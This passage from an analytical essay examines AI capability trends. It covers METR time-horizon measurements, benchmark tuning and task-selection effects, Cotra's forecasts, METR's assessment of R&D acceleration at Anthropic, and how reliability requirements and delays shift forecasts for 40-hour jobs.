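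The gap is larger at higher success rates. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most detailed case for divergence, based on 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam used the same models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate what METR's tests would have shown. His estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also projected an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

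The ratios of 33 and 41 are the fairer comparison because they use the same models on both sides, but one side of each ratio is extrapolated from an index rather than measured on METR's tasks.

Naam also responds to the objection that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Impossible tasks would matter much more at 80% success than at 50%. If no model could do 15% of the tasks, and success on the others fell with length at METR's average rate, a model would have to complete 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% of all tasks. This would reduce the 50% horizon by about a third and the 80% horizon by four-fifths. The 50% horizon would then be about 16 times the 80% horizon, close to OpenAI's ratio of three hours to 12 minutes. Large differences in difficulty between types of task could have the same effect, and OpenAI's figures for training-run checks and inference code suggest such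 differences.

According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's trend would predict. Such a gap would support the view that the two trends are diverging, but four months is barely longer than one doubling period. Employees may also have changed what they delegate. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. If people delegate harder work whenever a model improves, the measured horizon can grow slowly even though models are getting better at each kind of task.

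### When scores on a new test rise quickly

Scores on tests built from real work have also risen fast, which fits the delay hypothesis better. The best result on the Remote Labor Index went from 2.5% of freelance projects in October 2025 to 15.8% in mid-2026. Some of that gain came from a better test setup, which helps anyone who can use the same setup but doesn't show how much the models improved.

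Tuning to a benchmark is harder to detect. Once a test becomes well known, developers have a reason to train on similar tasks, and the resulting gains may not carry over to other work. SWE-Bench Pro scores rose by 57 points in eight months, and OpenAI then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Training on similar tasks can also teach skills that users need, so a rise in scores can reflect both tuning and progress.

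The way designers choose tasks can exaggerate the first gains on a benchmark. Suppose a designer tries each task once on the best current model and keeps only the tasks the model fails. The model's initial score is therefore zero. But a task it solves 40% of the time has a 60% chance of being kept, so the same model would score above zero on a second attempt. Part of the next model's lead would then come from the old model's bad luck on the first attempt. Running the old model again on the finished test would remove this error.

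How fast a score rises also depends on the test's slope, which is much steeper for ARC-AGI than for WeirdML. Scores can stop rising near the top. Lee's example is MMLU, a broad knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 86.4% in 2023. The best models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, largely because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

Evaluators can separate progress from tuning by running old and new models in the same setup on private tasks that developers have never seen. If the newer model's lead is much smaller there than on the public tasks, tuning probably explains much of the difference.

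### Forecasts that were too low and too high

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR predicted that the longest 50% horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. METR soon estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at around 12 hours. Cotra then wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and she raised her guess to over 100 hours.

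The 12-hour estimate had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so she also considered other evidence. The suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once but only four reliably. Agents had also built a web browser and a compiler from very precise specifications, work that would take people weeks or months.

The work-week time horizon reported in November is at the top of Cotra's January range and well below her revised guess. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks and her guess was for the end of December. Still, her January forecast seems to have been too low, though the revised guess may turn out too high.

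Cotra also suggests that horizons might soon matter less, because longer work is easier to divide. A one-hour debugging task is hard to split between people, but a month-long project splits more easily, and teams almost always divide work that would take one person years. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a larger project while others did the pieces. She doubts this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing up a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

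Her argument depends on the word "consistently". A project made of ten pieces, each with a 50% chance of success, has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding on every piece unless someone catches the failures. If each piece has a 99% chance of success, the project's chance is about 90%.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, combine the two hypotheses. They see model capabilities diverging, with a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They also think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of AI's effects more than progress in capabilities will, so the effects would arrive late even if models became reliable. They still call AI a transformative technology.

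Hong and colleagues place more of the blame on the benchmarks. Designers often build them to compare AI with earlier AI rather than with people, and favour tasks that are easy to grade. Scores on such benchmarks can rise rapidly well before any model meets an employer's standard. Hong and colleagues' staff tasks could eventually help test the delay hypothesis, because Epoch can give later models the same tasks and apply the same standard. The October and November results are too close together to show a trend.

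Lee expects a growing gap between the capabilities researchers can measure and those people care about, partly because it is hard to judge even human workers on long, open-ended projects. Even if models improve at such work as fast as they do at coding, researchers might have no good way to show it.

### Faster AI research at Anthropic

If long delegated work is useful anywhere, it should be useful at the companies that build the models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one of them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic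 supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

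METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. At 80%, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one instead of 1.9 times. That is a large gain for expert users, whose work with agents includes many jobs longer than a benchmark task.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out that the estimate applied to well-specified tasks. The main figure comes from benchmark scores, so it can't show that progress on open-ended work has also sped up. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

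Outsiders can't check much of the case for acceleration. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the important redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures do. It may, but METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz also notes that public models alone could support the argument that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The acceleration is clearer when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models.

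In its companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. Cotra went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

These results don't transfer easily to other users. Anthropic's researchers know how the models work and have unusual access to computing power. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. OpenAI expects its overall research progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write or the number of experiments they run, because research has many other bottlenecks.

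### How reliability and delay change a forecast

Suppose someone wants to know when agents will be able to do jobs that take a person 40 hours. A simple forecast is

wait = doubling time × log₂(job length ÷ current horizon at the required success rate)

If the 50% horizon is 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, AI systems will already complete 40-hour tasks half the time at that date, but 99% success will take another 22 months. Under Ord's original half-life model, the 99% horizon is only 0.0145 times as long as the 50% horizon, or about 35 minutes. It has to grow 69-fold to reach 40 hours, which takes 6.1 doublings.

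AI performance on real work may lag behind benchmark performance. The table adds a one-year delay to account for this, equivalent to a 50% horizon of about four hours today. In the last column, the horizon starts at the same four hours but takes twice as long to double, so the gap widens over time.

| Required success on a 40-hour job | Benchmark-style tasks | Real work, one-year delay | Real work, half the growth rate |
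|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | November 2026 | November 2027 | November 2028 |
| 80% | May 2027 | May 2028 | November 2029 |
| 99% | September 2028 | September 2029 | July 2032 |

Raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% adds 22 months to the forecast if performance on real work lags behind benchmark performance by a fixed delay, but 44 months if it improves at half the rate. The two forecasts therefore differ by almost three years for people who need near-certainty, compared with one year for people who can accept a 50% failure rate.

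The dates at 99% success are also the least certain. The 99% date for benchmark-style tasks moves from September 2028 to March 2029 with METR's logistic curve at its average slope, and to December 2029 with a Weibull curve of shape 0.6. Nobody has measured 99% horizons well enough to choose between these curves.

The calculation also assumes that horizons at every success rate grow equally fast, which may be too optimistic. In the figures posted by tdo, the 50% horizon rose by 49% between o3 and GPT-5, while the 80% horizon rose by 25%. Nguyen and Fithian also found that some doublings are harder than others, and the 99% horizon in this example has yet to grow through the harder range above 30 minutes.

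Someone who checks the work along the way doesn't have to wait for 99% reliability. Under the half-life model, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 93% chance of finishing each four-hour piece of a 40-hour job. If the person has the agent redo each failed piece, the agent needs about 11 attempts on average to finish all ten. An agent with the four-hour horizon assumed for real work needs about 20. Both figures assume that the job divides cleanly, that a new attempt can succeed where the last one failed, and that the person notices every failure.
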